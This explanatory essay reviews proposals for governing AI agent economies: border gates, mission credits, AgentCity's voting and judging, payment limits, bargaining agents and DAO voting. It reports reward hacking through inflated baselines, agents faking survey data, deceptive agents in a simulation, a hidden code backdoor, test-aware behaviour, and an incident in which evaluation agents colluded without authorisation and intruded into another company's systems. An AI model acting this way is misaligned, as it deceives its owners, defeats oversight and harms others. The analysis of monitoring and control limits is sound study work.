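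Equal budgets also require the organiser to know which accounts belong to the same person, since someone with ten accounts would collect 1,000 credits instead of 100. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, a method of showing that an account belongs to one unique human without necessarily revealing who. Proof of personhood would not help people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them, and better agents would still bid more skilfully with the same 100 credits.

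### Paying agents to pursue public goals

In the second design, a "mission economy", a public body chooses a goal and agents earn currency for progress towards it. Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should shape markets around large social problems.

A university might pay its AI agents in credits to cut electricity use at peak times. Suppose it normally uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in the busiest hour and pays one credit for each kilowatt-hour saved. The agents that run the heating, laboratories and car chargers reduce consumption to 850 and earn 150 credits, which they can spend on computing time. If the heating agent relied on another agent's weather forecast, it would pay that agent part of its earnings. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to pass payment on to others that made useful contributions, so that agents have a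 reason to specialise.

The agents could also earn credits without saving anything. If they ran the heating harder while the university was measuring normal consumption, they might raise the baseline to 1,200. They could then return to 1,000 and collect 200 credits. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this risk, known as reward hacking, but hope that clearly defined missions will be easier for agents to follow than human values in general.

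The credits also need to be worth something to the agents' owners. If the credits only buy computing time, owners who already have enough of it will ignore the mission. More owners will take part if they can exchange credits for dollars, but this makes the border between the two economies more permeable.

Mission policies have a mixed record even without AI, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that many have yet to produce results. They cite a 2023 critique by Kirchherr and colleagues, who object that such policies treat contested goals as obviously good, rely on top-down control, involve too narrow a range of participants, favour particular industries and overlook side effects. For example, a mission to protect the environment could slow growth in poorer countries. Paying for outcomes rather than for chosen technologies would make it harder to favour an industry. Someone would still have to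 decide which outcomes deserve payment, and Tomašev and colleagues leave that to consensus and democratic processes that they do not design.

### Several gates instead of one border

An economy can be open in one respect and closed in another. Donnat therefore replaces the single border with six gates, each of which regulators could open, close or make conditional: legal recognition, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and the labour market. The conditions would depend on how independently an agent carries out each of Donnat's eight functions. The trading agent described earlier has this profile:

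| Function | What it covers | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Choosing and collecting data | High |
| Modelling | Interpreting the data | High |
| Planning | Working out strategies | High |
| Decision-making | Choosing between conflicting aims | Moderate |
| Execution | Acting on the decision | Moderate |
| Orchestration | Creating and directing other agents | Low |
| Memory | Deciding what to keep between sessions | Moderate |
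| Learning | Changing its own behaviour from experience | Low |

Donnat sketches four rules that use the full profile:

| Gate | The rule applies if these are high | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | Perception and learning | Fewer data requests, with a record of all data collected |
| Labour market | Planning and execution | A person approves each task |
| Scarce resources | Orchestration and learning | A cap on computing power unless a person authorises more |
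| Finance | Orchestration | No access to credit or share markets unless a verified person co-authorises it |

None of the four applies to the trading agent as it stands. If the firm let it create other agents, its orchestration rating would rise and the finance rule would require a person's co-authorisation. This requirement makes sense because an agent that can create others could also multiply its borrowing.

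However, the rules do not cover a simpler change. When the firm in the example lifts the agent's position limits, execution becomes highly independent while orchestration stays low. Only the labour-market rule then applies, and it does not limit the size of the agent's trades. Donnat separately suggests that agents with unrestricted execution and access to several kinds of financial instrument should have to disclose their positions and counterparties or accept delays in clearing. The four rules are only illustrations, but the gap shows that a detailed profile helps only if regulators tie each gate to the right function.

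Regulators would also need a reliable profile of each agent. A firm could understate its agent's independence, and the agent could misrepresent itself. Donnat leaves enforcement as an open problem. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes basing permissions on tests of an agent's robustness, including whether it obeys constraints and how reliably it handles facts. The weakest result would limit what the agent may do, so strong planning could not compensate for a tendency to ignore instructions. Permissions would weaken over time, and random new tests would catch agents that had changed since they passed. Tests would be harder to cheat than self-descriptions, though an agent might still behave better when it recognised a test.

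### Human-only services and limits on wealth

Some proposals would keep agents out of parts of the human economy. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) recommends creating "human-only" service zones and writing limits on wealth concentration into the software that agents use to trade. It also mentions taxes on agents' surplus. It gives each of these ideas only part of a sentence and does not explain how they would work.

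A city could create a human-only zone through licensing, much as it licenses taxi drivers. An inspector can see who is providing bedside care, but a human counsellor working online could copy an agent's answers, and the client would probably never know. Proof of personhood would not solve this, because it shows who holds an account but not who wrote the advice.

Such zones would preserve some jobs and keep people practised in work they might need to take back from AI. But customers would pay more wherever agents could do the job more cheaply. The jobs would also depend on people having other income to spend, so the zones could not support everyone if most human wages disappeared.

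In Xu's design, a limit on wealth conflicts with the aim of letting any program that can generate a cryptographic key join without approval. If the software allowed no account to hold more than 1 million credits, an agent with 5 million could split them across five accounts. The limit would therefore have to apply to owners. The identity system in Tomašev and colleagues' follow-up paper would make that possible by linking every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner, but it would also exclude the independent agents that Xu's design is meant to serve.

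### Who would maintain the border

All these designs give owners a reason to let money and services leak across the border. Suppose 100 firms run agents behind it, and each can earn an extra $1 million a year by secretly connecting its agents to ordinary banks. Each leak adds $5 million to the expected cost of a crash, which the 100 firms share equally. A firm that leaks gains $1 million and bears only $50,000 of the cost it creates. If all 100 leak, each gains $1 million but bears $5 million. Tomašev and colleagues similarly describe permeability as a collective result that no single actor controls.

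Harm can also cross the border through legal trade. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem" in their follow-up paper. They argue that the agents' economy is valuable because it affects the outside world, but that every channel that makes it useful could also carry harm. They want people to check consequential outputs before release, but concede that a capable system could manipulate the checkers or send them more than they could read.

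A tight border would also weaken the case for peace through trade. If fees and delays at the border halved the gain from each trade in Salib and Goldstein's model, it would take 3,334 trades instead of 1,667 for the gains from peace to outweigh those from a surprise attack. A border that let through routine trade but blocked loans and sudden large transfers would weaken the case less, if regulators could distinguish routine trade from the rest.

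In a decentralised system, banks, cloud companies and suppliers would enforce some of these rules if they refused to deal with unregistered agents for their own protection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could also prohibit transactions with such agents. The register is harder to decentralise. Their follow-up paper puts it in a central directory, whose operator could exclude competitors or come under political pressure. If several registers competed instead, agents' owners would have reason to choose the least demanding one, unless banks and suppliers refused to recognise it.

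Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials in which agents manage, for example, a university's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. These trials could show whether agents game the measurements and whether circuit breakers work. They would provide less evidence about enforcement, because a university that owns the meters and the network can disconnect any agent that breaks its rules.

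## Agents that write rules and humans who judge them

A border controls what passes between two economies, but the agents behind it still need rules for dealing with one another. If they make thousands of working arrangements a day, people won't have time to draft them all. In some designs, agents therefore write the detailed rules, while people act as founders and judges.

An earlier and looser idea is a social contract in code. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) suggests recording an agreement between humans and AI agents on a blockchain, with rules and incentives for both. (The third co-author is an AI trading agent.) The paper draws on contract theory, the branch of economics about designing rewards so that people who pursue their own interests also serve someone else's. A smart contract could, for example, pay tokens to an agent for accurate work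 and to a person for checking it. It could also issue non-transferable credentials that record past conduct, so that nobody could buy a good reputation.

Chaffer and colleagues present this as a theoretical framework and leave later research to test whether such incentives would work. The incentives would depend on how much a cheating agent stands to lose and how often cheating is caught. Suppose an agent is paid 10 tokens for a survey of milk prices. An honest survey costs it 4 tokens in computing time, leaving 6, while an invented one costs nothing. If the agent must first pay a deposit of 10 tokens, and loses both the deposit and the fee if caught, honesty pays better only when checkers catch more than 20% of invented surveys. A deposit of 90 tokens would lower that threshold to 4%. The social contract therefore needs somebody to check the work, and Chaffer and colleagues cite research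 suggesting that opaque AI systems cost more to check than other people do.

### Dividing power between agents and people

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates its own work. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes separating these powers, as many states separate their legislature, executive and courts. As evidence of the problem, Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. These agents gained wealth 234% faster than honest ones. This suggests that deception can be profitable where rules are weak, but not that separating powers would prevent it. Ruan also has an interest in the proposed solution, since the paper comes from the NetX Foundation and the solution uses NetX's own blockchain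 and token.

AgentCity, a design from April 2026, applies the same separation to agents with many different owners. Agents write the working rules, software carries them out, and humans judge what goes wrong. Its designers believe that if every agent answers to its owner, the agents as a group will also do what people want.

The rules sit at three levels:

| Level | What it settles | Who writes it |
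|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | Who may take part, and for what purpose | Humans |
| Meta-contracts | How agents vote, how software runs tasks and how humans judge | Humans |
| Operational contracts | Individual tasks, with their budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents |

Agents can't change the first two levels. To join, each agent must also pay a deposit and register a human principal who answers for it. Any tool or further agent it creates inherits the same principal.

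### How agents pass a rule

Suppose a group of cafés wants a weekly survey of milk prices. An agent proposes how to divide the work into tasks and finds at least five sponsors. Before any debate, a clerk agent publishes data on past performance, and a straw poll records the other agents' views before they can influence one another. The agents then discuss the proposals for up to three rounds, speaking in random order and giving reasons.

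At least 60% of the agents must vote for the result to count. Each has one vote, whatever its wealth or reputation, and ranks all the plans. Nine agents might rank three plans like this:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

AgentCity compares the plans in pairs, a procedure called Copeland's method. Five of the nine agents prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C, so B wins both contests and becomes the group's plan. A would have won, with four votes, if only first choices counted. If two plans win the same number of contests, the one with the smaller worst defeat ranks higher.

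Software then checks that the winning plan stays within budget, respects the separation of powers and puts its tasks in a workable order, and that some agent has the skills the plan needs. A clerk agent copies the plan's terms into a standard contract, and a program compares the contract with the plan item by item. If a task is still too big for one agent, the whole process repeats for that task.

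Because each agent has one vote, an owner with twenty agents has twenty votes. The registration deposit makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it. AgentCity also searches for agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar, although agents that run on the same model might agree without colluding. The designers concede that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, could escape detection. They claim only that manipulating a vote would cost more than it gained.

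### What happens when a task goes wrong

Agents bid for each task, and software scores the bids on quality and price:

score = 0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − bid ÷ budget)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and "fit" measures how well the agent's skills match the task. If the budget for the milk survey is 100 tokens, two bids might compare as follows:

| | Reputation | Fit | Bid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
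| Established agent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.512 |
| Cheap newcomer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.480 |

The established agent wins, but this time it invents the prices instead of collecting them. AgentCity's procedure would then run roughly as follows.

1. **Record:** Before anyone evaluates the survey, the agent has to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its work log. If it edits the log later, the fingerprint will no longer match.
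2. **Alarm:** Software compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If two independent measures both find something abnormal, the software freezes the task and alerts the human judges.
3. **Second opinion:** If the behaviour looks normal but the task is valuable, other agents repeat the survey. When their prices differ from the first agent's and the result remains in dispute, the case also goes to humans.
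4. **Judgment:** A panel of at least five people examines the record. Nobody whose own agent took part may sit on it.
5. **Sanction:** The agent's owner loses some or all of the deposit. The agent loses reputation, and the panel can freeze it.

Losing reputation weakens the agent's later bids. Suppose the old reputation counts for 80% of the new one (an illustrative figure) and the invented survey scores zero. The agent's reputation then drops from 0.9 to 0.72, the same bid scores 0.426, and the newcomer gets the next survey. Meanwhile, the agents can redesign and reassign the failed task up to three times.

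All of this depends on the alarm or the second opinion working. Invented prices might look enough like the agent's usual output to avoid triggering the alarm, and a low-value task might never get a second survey. If the agents that repeat a valuable task all run on the same model, they may make the same mistake. The designers also admit that an owner willing to lose the deposit can keep instructing an agent to misbehave until somebody notices.

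### A planned test with a simulated judge

The designers planned to test AgentCity in a simulated economy where agents share limited resources and have to produce something together. The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds on 250 tasks, with ten runs in each of four configurations:

| Configuration | Rules the agents live under |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Emergent | Norms written into their instructions, with no contracts to enforce them |
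| Structural | Contracts that agents vote for and software enforces |
| Full | The same contracts, plus economic incentives and a simulated human judge |

Of the 200 agents, 60% would be cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. At round 100 the researchers would introduce a shock by adding 15 adversarial agents, removing 20 agents with high reputations, and making one completed stage of the project fail a quality audit. Five of the new agents would vote as a bloc. A second experiment would compare only the baseline and full configurations, with 50 to 1,000 agents.

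The designers predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the project's ten stages in the full configuration and less than 40% in the baseline. The April version reports no results, except that trials with five agents showed the experiment was feasible. The designers promise the findings in a later revision and a companion paper.

Even good results would be weak evidence about human judges. The full configuration adds the incentives and the judge together, so the comparison could not show which helped. The judge would also be a program that applies fixed rules, and the designers acknowledge that this makes it more consistent than people would be. The voting bloc would be unusually easy to find, because its five members would submit identical rankings. With ten runs per configuration, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences.

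### What the human judges have to get right

AgentCity assumes that enough of its judges are competent and act in good faith. Otherwise, according to its designers, the process becomes a rubber stamp. If the panel fails and most of the agents are hostile, nothing stops the agents from passing harmful rules or the software from enforcing them.

The designers' own estimates suggest that competent reviewers will be hard to secure. The clerk agent that turns plans into contracts could hide a backdoor in the code, such as an extra instruction that runs only when it receives a secret input. Automatic checks would catch missing permissions or reordered tasks, but not a backdoor like this. If both the clerk and the separate service that compiles its code were compromised, the last defence would be a human reviewer, who the designers estimate would find the backdoor only 30–50% of the time. They consider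 their standard for reviewers, a computer science degree and ten hours of training, inadequate for this job, and they recommend hiring a professional auditor for high-risk projects.

The system relies partly on deposits to keep judges honest, and a two-thirds majority of judges can confiscate a colleague's deposit. The designers calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67–80% of a project's value, and they conclude that a bribe would be irrational. That holds only if the briber stands to gain less than the bribe costs. A competitor might value the project's failure more highly than the project itself.

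### How much people can check

Judges also need time. AgentCity gives the example of a project with 50 linked programs, each of which depends on three others. An auditor who spends five minutes on each of the 150 links needs 12.5 hours. Four such projects would take 50 hours to audit, although agents might complete all four in less than two hours. If another company owns half the programs, the auditor can't see how those are linked. AgentCity records every link on a public blockchain, so the auditor could see them all but would still need the 50 hours. The public record also doesn't show what happens inside each program.

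People can save time by checking a random sample. Suppose agents take 200,000 actions a day and people check 2,000 of them, or 1%. The chance of catching a fault depends on how often it occurs:

| Actions with the fault | Chance of catching it if reviewers always recognise it | If they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

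The middle column is calculated as 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of faulty actions, and the last column uses 0.995 instead of 0.99. Random checks are therefore useful against repeated faults, such as an agent overcharging on every order, but almost useless against a single large theft. People would have to check 190,000 actions a day to have a 95% chance of catching one bad act.

Penalties can make up for some of the missing checks. AgentCity's designers want the chance of detection multiplied by the deposit lost to exceed what an agent could gain by cheating. If the chance of detection is 1% and the gain is $50, the owner has to lose more than $5,000. Deposits that large would deter cheats but also keep out people with little money.

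An automated checker could help human reviewers choose which actions to examine. If it flagged 90% of bad acts and 1% of good ones, it would flag about 2,000 of the 200,000 actions, and the same reviewers could examine all of them. The chance of catching a single bad act would rise from 1% to 90%, provided they recognised it. But if the checker has the same blind spot as the agent, it will flag that kind of fault no more often than it flags good work, and the chance returns to about 1%. Reviewers who trusted the checker might not realise this unless they also checked some actions at random.

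### When checking is the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around this problem. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. Human checking therefore replaces intelligence as the main limit on what an economy can usefully produce. The two costs divide work into four zones:

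| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. They worry most about cases where firms can profit from using agents whose work nobody has verified.

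Suppose an agent writes a technical report for $1. The report is worth $100 to the firm, and an expert could find any serious error for $60. The report has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cause $20,000 of harm, of which the firm would have to pay only $1,000.

| | Firm's expected gain | Expected gain after all harm |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $89 | −$101 |
| Expert check | $39 | $39 |

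The firm does better without the check, although society as a whole would do better with it. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms bear such costs. If this firm had to pay the full $20,000, it would choose the check. However, liability has little effect on a company that is too poor to pay, which was also an objection to Argentina's automated companies.

Their theory also implies that fewer people will be able to check agents' work. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that gives all its junior tasks to agents will have fewer people who can supervise those agents later. Senior staff speed this up when they write down what they know, because their notes become training data for the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues think that practice in AI-driven simulations could help people gain experience faster. They also want governments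 to treat checking tools and reliable reference data as public goods.

These are theoretical predictions, and the gap between doing and checking will vary across kinds of work. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, a program verified every puzzle solution, but nobody can check a hiring decision or a ten-year investment that way. The theory also poses a problem for AgentCity, whose judges need to be experts in work that agents would by then have been doing for years.

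### Letting agents act within limits

Another way to save human time is to set limits in advance and ask people only about exceptions. Wang (2026) describes the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (*AESP*), software that stands between an agent and the cryptographic key that signs its payments. It is meant to let agents do business while a person keeps the final say over money.

The software puts every payment through eight checks:

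- the size of the payment
- the time of day
- whether the recipient is on an approved list
- whether the blockchain is on an approved list
- whether the type of transaction is on an approved list
- whether this is the first payment to that recipient
- whether enough money would remain in the account
- whether the payment fits the budget

A payment that passes all eight goes through automatically. If it fails any of them, the owner has to approve it on a phone or in a browser. Important changes to the limits, such as a higher spending cap, also require biometric confirmation. The owner can freeze the agent at any time.

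The café owner could let the agent pay approved suppliers up to $300 per payment and $1,500 a week. A $250 order from the usual dairy would go through overnight if the owner allowed payments at that hour, but a first order from a new dairy would wait for the owner's approval. The agent could split a $900 order into three payments to stay within the $300 limit, but all three would count towards the weekly budget. No check would stop the agent from paying the usual dairy 10% too much every week, because the checks only cover whether a payment is within bounds, not whether it is a good idea.

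The design also relies on the agent having no other way to reach the key. Wang states that the protection is void if a hijacked agent can call the signing function directly. The software therefore has to run in a separate environment, keep the limits where the agent can't edit them, and read the amount and recipient from the payment itself rather than trust the agent's description. If the owner installs it carelessly, the agent could bypass all eight checks.

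Wang has built the software and written 208 tests of its parts. Wang hypothesises, but has not yet shown, that it will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Even if it meets that target, an organisation whose agents make 200,000 legitimate payments a day could have to review 10,000 of them. This would take 20 people working as fast as the employee who approves 500 payments a day, with the same problems of time and attention. The design suits a café with a few exceptions a week better than a large firm.

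### What agents do together

Limits on individual payments don't reveal what agents are doing as a group. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recounts a July 2026 case that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported on in August. About 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided tasks among themselves. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

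These agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not trading, so the case provides little evidence of how often agents in a market would collude. But it shows a gap in AgentCity's central claim. All the agents ran in one company's evaluations, so a register of principals would have identified who was responsible for them but not revealed that they were cooperating. AgentCity looks for coordination in how agents vote, so it could miss agents that coordinate by other means and vote differently from one another.

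Accountability also doesn't help when nobody breaks a rule. AgentCity's sanctions would not stop the dairy owners' agents in the earlier example from all cutting labour costs, because each would be doing what its owner wanted.

### Seven principles applied to AgentCity

Törnberg argues that aligning each agent separately will not be enough, and that researchers should also study the rules under which agents interact. He derives seven principles from research on cooperation, science and organisations, and illustrates them with AI agents that do scientific research. For example, an agent's operator might earn credits by reviewing other agents' papers and spend them to submit new ones. These principles are a useful check on AgentCity, although Törnberg does not discuss it.

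| Principle | What it asks for | How AgentCity compares |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Those who use shared services help to provide them | Fees and penalties pay for shared services, but default monthly income is $51,000 against $98,700 of spending |
| Accountable authority | Clear powers, open records and independent appeals | The judges' powers are explicit, but the panel that imposes a freeze also decides whether to lift it |
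| Separate functions | Different bodies do the work and evaluate it | This is the core of the design, though some roles overlap |
| Independent views | Agreement comes from varied models and separate judgments | Agents state their views before debating, but many may share a model |
| Criticism and correction | Results stay open to challenge | Agents can revise a failed task up to three times |
| Human direction | People set the goals and limits, and answer to those affected | The people who provide the money set the goals |
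| Learning | People test the rules and change those that fail | Agents revise the rules for tasks, and humans control the procedures |

AgentCity does best at separating functions, but the separation is incomplete. The human panel can amend the constitution as well as judge cases under it, so judges who dislike a rule could rewrite it. The Regulator, one of the clerk agents, supplies the evidence for debates, checks whether approved plans are constitutional and helps to update agents' reputations. A biased Regulator could therefore influence what agents believe, which of their plans survive and who wins the work. The designers assume that all the clerk agents are trustworthy and leave the case of untrustworthy ones to future work.

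Another weakness is that the agents may not be independent. The designers recommend using models from several companies, but their main experiment would rely mostly on one. Agreement among 200 copies of a model may be little better evidence than the opinion of one copy. AgentCity's search for similar rankings can't easily distinguish conspiring agents from agents that share the same errors.

The principles are untested too. Törnberg warns that credits for reviewing could encourage superficial reviews, and that giving authority to agents with good records could concentrate power. He wants researchers to put matched groups of agents under different rules and compare the results, much as AgentCity's designers plan to do. His own example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal he designed and runs for AI agents. It puts five of the seven principles into practice, but not human direction.

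Experiments could measure whether agents keep to the goals that people set, but Törnberg notes that they can't determine whether those goals are legitimate. He argues that the people with authority over agents must themselves answer to those whom the agents affect. AgentCity recognises two kinds of human principal: those who fund the economy and define its purpose, and those who own the agents. If its agents ran a town's food supply, a resident who had neither invested nor registered an agent would have no vote on the agents' purpose, even if every agent obeyed its owner and every judge was honest.

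## Personal agents and the human vote

People AgentCity leaves out might gain a say if everyone had a personal agent, an AI that bargains or votes for one person according to that person's wishes. This agent could settle disputes over noise and traffic with the neighbours' agents, or vote on more questions than its owner has time to study.

### A dispute over noise

The case for bargaining agents goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining took little time and money. Suppose a café earns $300 a night from live music every Friday, and its only neighbour would need $200 a night to make up for the lost sleep.

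If the café has the right to play music, the neighbour would pay up to $200 for quiet, which isn't enough to stop the music. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, the café can buy permission to play for, say, $250.

| | Music plays | Café's gain | Neighbour's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café has the right to play | Yes | $300 | −$200 |
| Neighbour has the right to quiet | Yes | $50 | $50 |

The music plays whoever holds the initial right, and the total gain is $100, but the right determines who gets it. If the neighbour's loss were $400, the music would stop either way, because the neighbour would either refuse permission or pay the café more than $300 to stop.

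Real bargaining takes time and money. If the $250 deal required $150 in legal fees, the fees would exceed what the two sides gained together, so they wouldn't make the deal. A neighbour with a right to quiet would then stop music that was worth more than the harm it did. Cities usually handle this with a general rule, such as no music after 10 p.m., which also applies on streets where nobody minds.

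*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could make bargaining almost free, so that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. Its author, Krier, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that asks a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery truck's agent either pays the residents a "clean air fee" or takes another route, while a neighbour in labour passes without paying. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within moments and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

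### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

The café example depended on the neighbour being able to pay. Suppose instead that the neighbour is a nurse on early shifts who would need $400 to put up with the music but can spare only $50 to stop it. With a right to quiet, the nurse refuses the café's best offer and the music stops. Without that right, the nurse can offer only $50 and the music continues. The initial right therefore determines whether the music continues, as well as who pays, however easy the bargaining is.

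Krier accepts this. He writes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash, and that people tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He therefore calls the choice of initial rights constitutional and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He would also let communities settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of payment. Somebody would still have to decide which questions are settled by vote and which by payment, and wealthy residents would have reason to prefer payment.

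Bargaining also becomes harder when many people can refuse. Suppose the café has 20 neighbours who each have a right to quiet and would each accept $10 to give it up. The café could pay them $200 and still gain $100. But if each neighbour holds out for $20, the café must pay $400, which is more than the $300 the deal is worth to it, and the deal fails. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which everyone privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the figures into one offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that nobody would then gain by exaggerating.

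The neighbour whose figure sets the price, however, can gain by exaggerating. If 19 neighbours need $10 and one needs $14, the lowest common price that satisfies everyone is $14, or $280 in total. The last neighbour can claim to need $15, and the café will still pay. If that neighbour really needs $20, the common price comes to $400 and the deal fails, although the neighbours' combined loss is only $210. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result about this problem in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. AI agents can speed up the exchange of offers, including exaggerated ones.

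Krier proposes to deter extreme demands by taxing people on the price they claim. A homeowner who declares a house worth $10 million in order to block a building would pay tax on $10 million, or $100,000 a year at a 1% rate. He also wants residents who veto a project to reimburse others for what they lose. These charges would discourage bluffing, but they would also fall on a pensioner who would honestly refuse any likely offer. Residents would also no longer have a full right to refuse, because they would have to pay to use it.

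Some people will break their agreements. Krier would have software hold payments in escrow and keep records of agents' conduct, but he still relies on courts to make a trucking company pay its fee. He also leaves protection against violence to the state, since nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen. The state may also break its promises, and no outside court can stop it. Krier hopes public records and automated audits would make doing so more politically damaging.

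A reader's comment under the essay points out that some bargaining costs are useful because they show how much somebody cares. AI already makes it trivial to send employers many tailored CVs, so employers learn less about an applicant from a tailored CV. Similarly, a factory's owners might learn little from 10,000 objections sent by residents' agents about how many residents had thought about the pollution.

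### Markets where agents traded for people

Krier expects access to good agents to become fairly equal, as access to phones has, and suggests public vouchers for people who can't afford an agent. An experiment with real goods gives some reason for doubt. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Anthropic ran a one-week market in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, who each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, and Claude agents then did all the haggling. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

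Anthropic also ran a hidden comparison using four versions of the market, only one of which determined who actually received what, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents closed about two more deals on average. They also earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying.

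The average deal was worth about $22, so these gaps are substantial. People with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage, so they would be unlikely to complain or switch. Someone with a voucher for a basic agent could therefore lose a little on every deal without knowing it. However, the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made both models, and they had little at stake. A housing market with strangers on both sides could produce larger gaps or none.

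In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a larger, more artificial market in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. All the customers and businesses were synthetic. The assistants did not know which business could meet a request or at what price, and the businesses did not know the customers' budgets. The agents had to search, exchange messages, make offers and send payments.

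The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when their search tool worked perfectly. Performance fell sharply as the market grew, which is a problem for Krier's picture of agents that bargain with millions of others. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A restaurant would therefore gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. The market's operator could collect offers for a minute and show them together in random order, but businesses would still look for other biases to exploit.

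In 2026, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* compared simulated markets of LLM agents with a 2011 experiment on people. The sellers were experts, like mechanics, who knew more than the buyers about what the buyers needed. More agents than people took part in trade, but the agents' business went to fewer experts. Some buyers kept returning even when they would have earned more by staying out, so a personal agent that is eager to trade can still serve its owner badly.

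These are early tests, and newer models may avoid some of the errors. Differences between agents may come from how developers build them as well as from the underlying model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), which sets up a tournament between rival designs, cites research on games in which a language model that chose its moves directly usually lost to an agent that combined a model of the game with search. Market rules also matter. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing technical standards let agents reach a service, pay for it and prove who they are, but don't determine who gets a resource that many agents want. That review cites research in which agents bargaining without a mediating mechanism produced systematically unbalanced results.

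### How people vote in DAOs

DAOs ask their members to vote far more often than states do, so they show how much voting people will tolerate. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) collected 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs for *DAO-AI*, 890 of them from Balancer. A member who spent ten minutes on each of Balancer's proposals would have needed about 148 hours. Turnout in DAOs is often well below 10% of eligible members, according to research that Capponi and colleagues cite.

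Most DAOs also give one vote per token, which concentrates power among large holders. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. In the 36 that require members to register tokens before a vote, members had registered an average of only 21% of their tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.54% of them project insiders had enough votes, on average, to control decisions alone. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that concentration at the exchange Uniswap fell between 2020 and 2022 but was still high at the end of that period.

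Many DAOs let members who don't want to vote pass their votes to a delegate. Pahari and colleagues found that this often concentrates power further. In a fifth of the DAOs they studied, the ten largest delegates held over 5 percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters did, and in Gitcoin the gap was 19.5 points. Websites for choosing a delegate may add to this concentration. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) describes one, Tally, that can rank delegates by how many votes or supporters they already have but not by whether they share the user's views.

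Members will give up their votes for convenience and income. Curve, a currency exchange run as a DAO, gives the most voting power to members who lock up their tokens for four years. A service called Convex locks the tokens for them, passes on most of the profits, and gives them a substitute token they can sell at any time, but it keeps the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53% of Curve's voting power. A company that offered free personal agents could collect political influence in much the same way.

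### Buterin's voting agents

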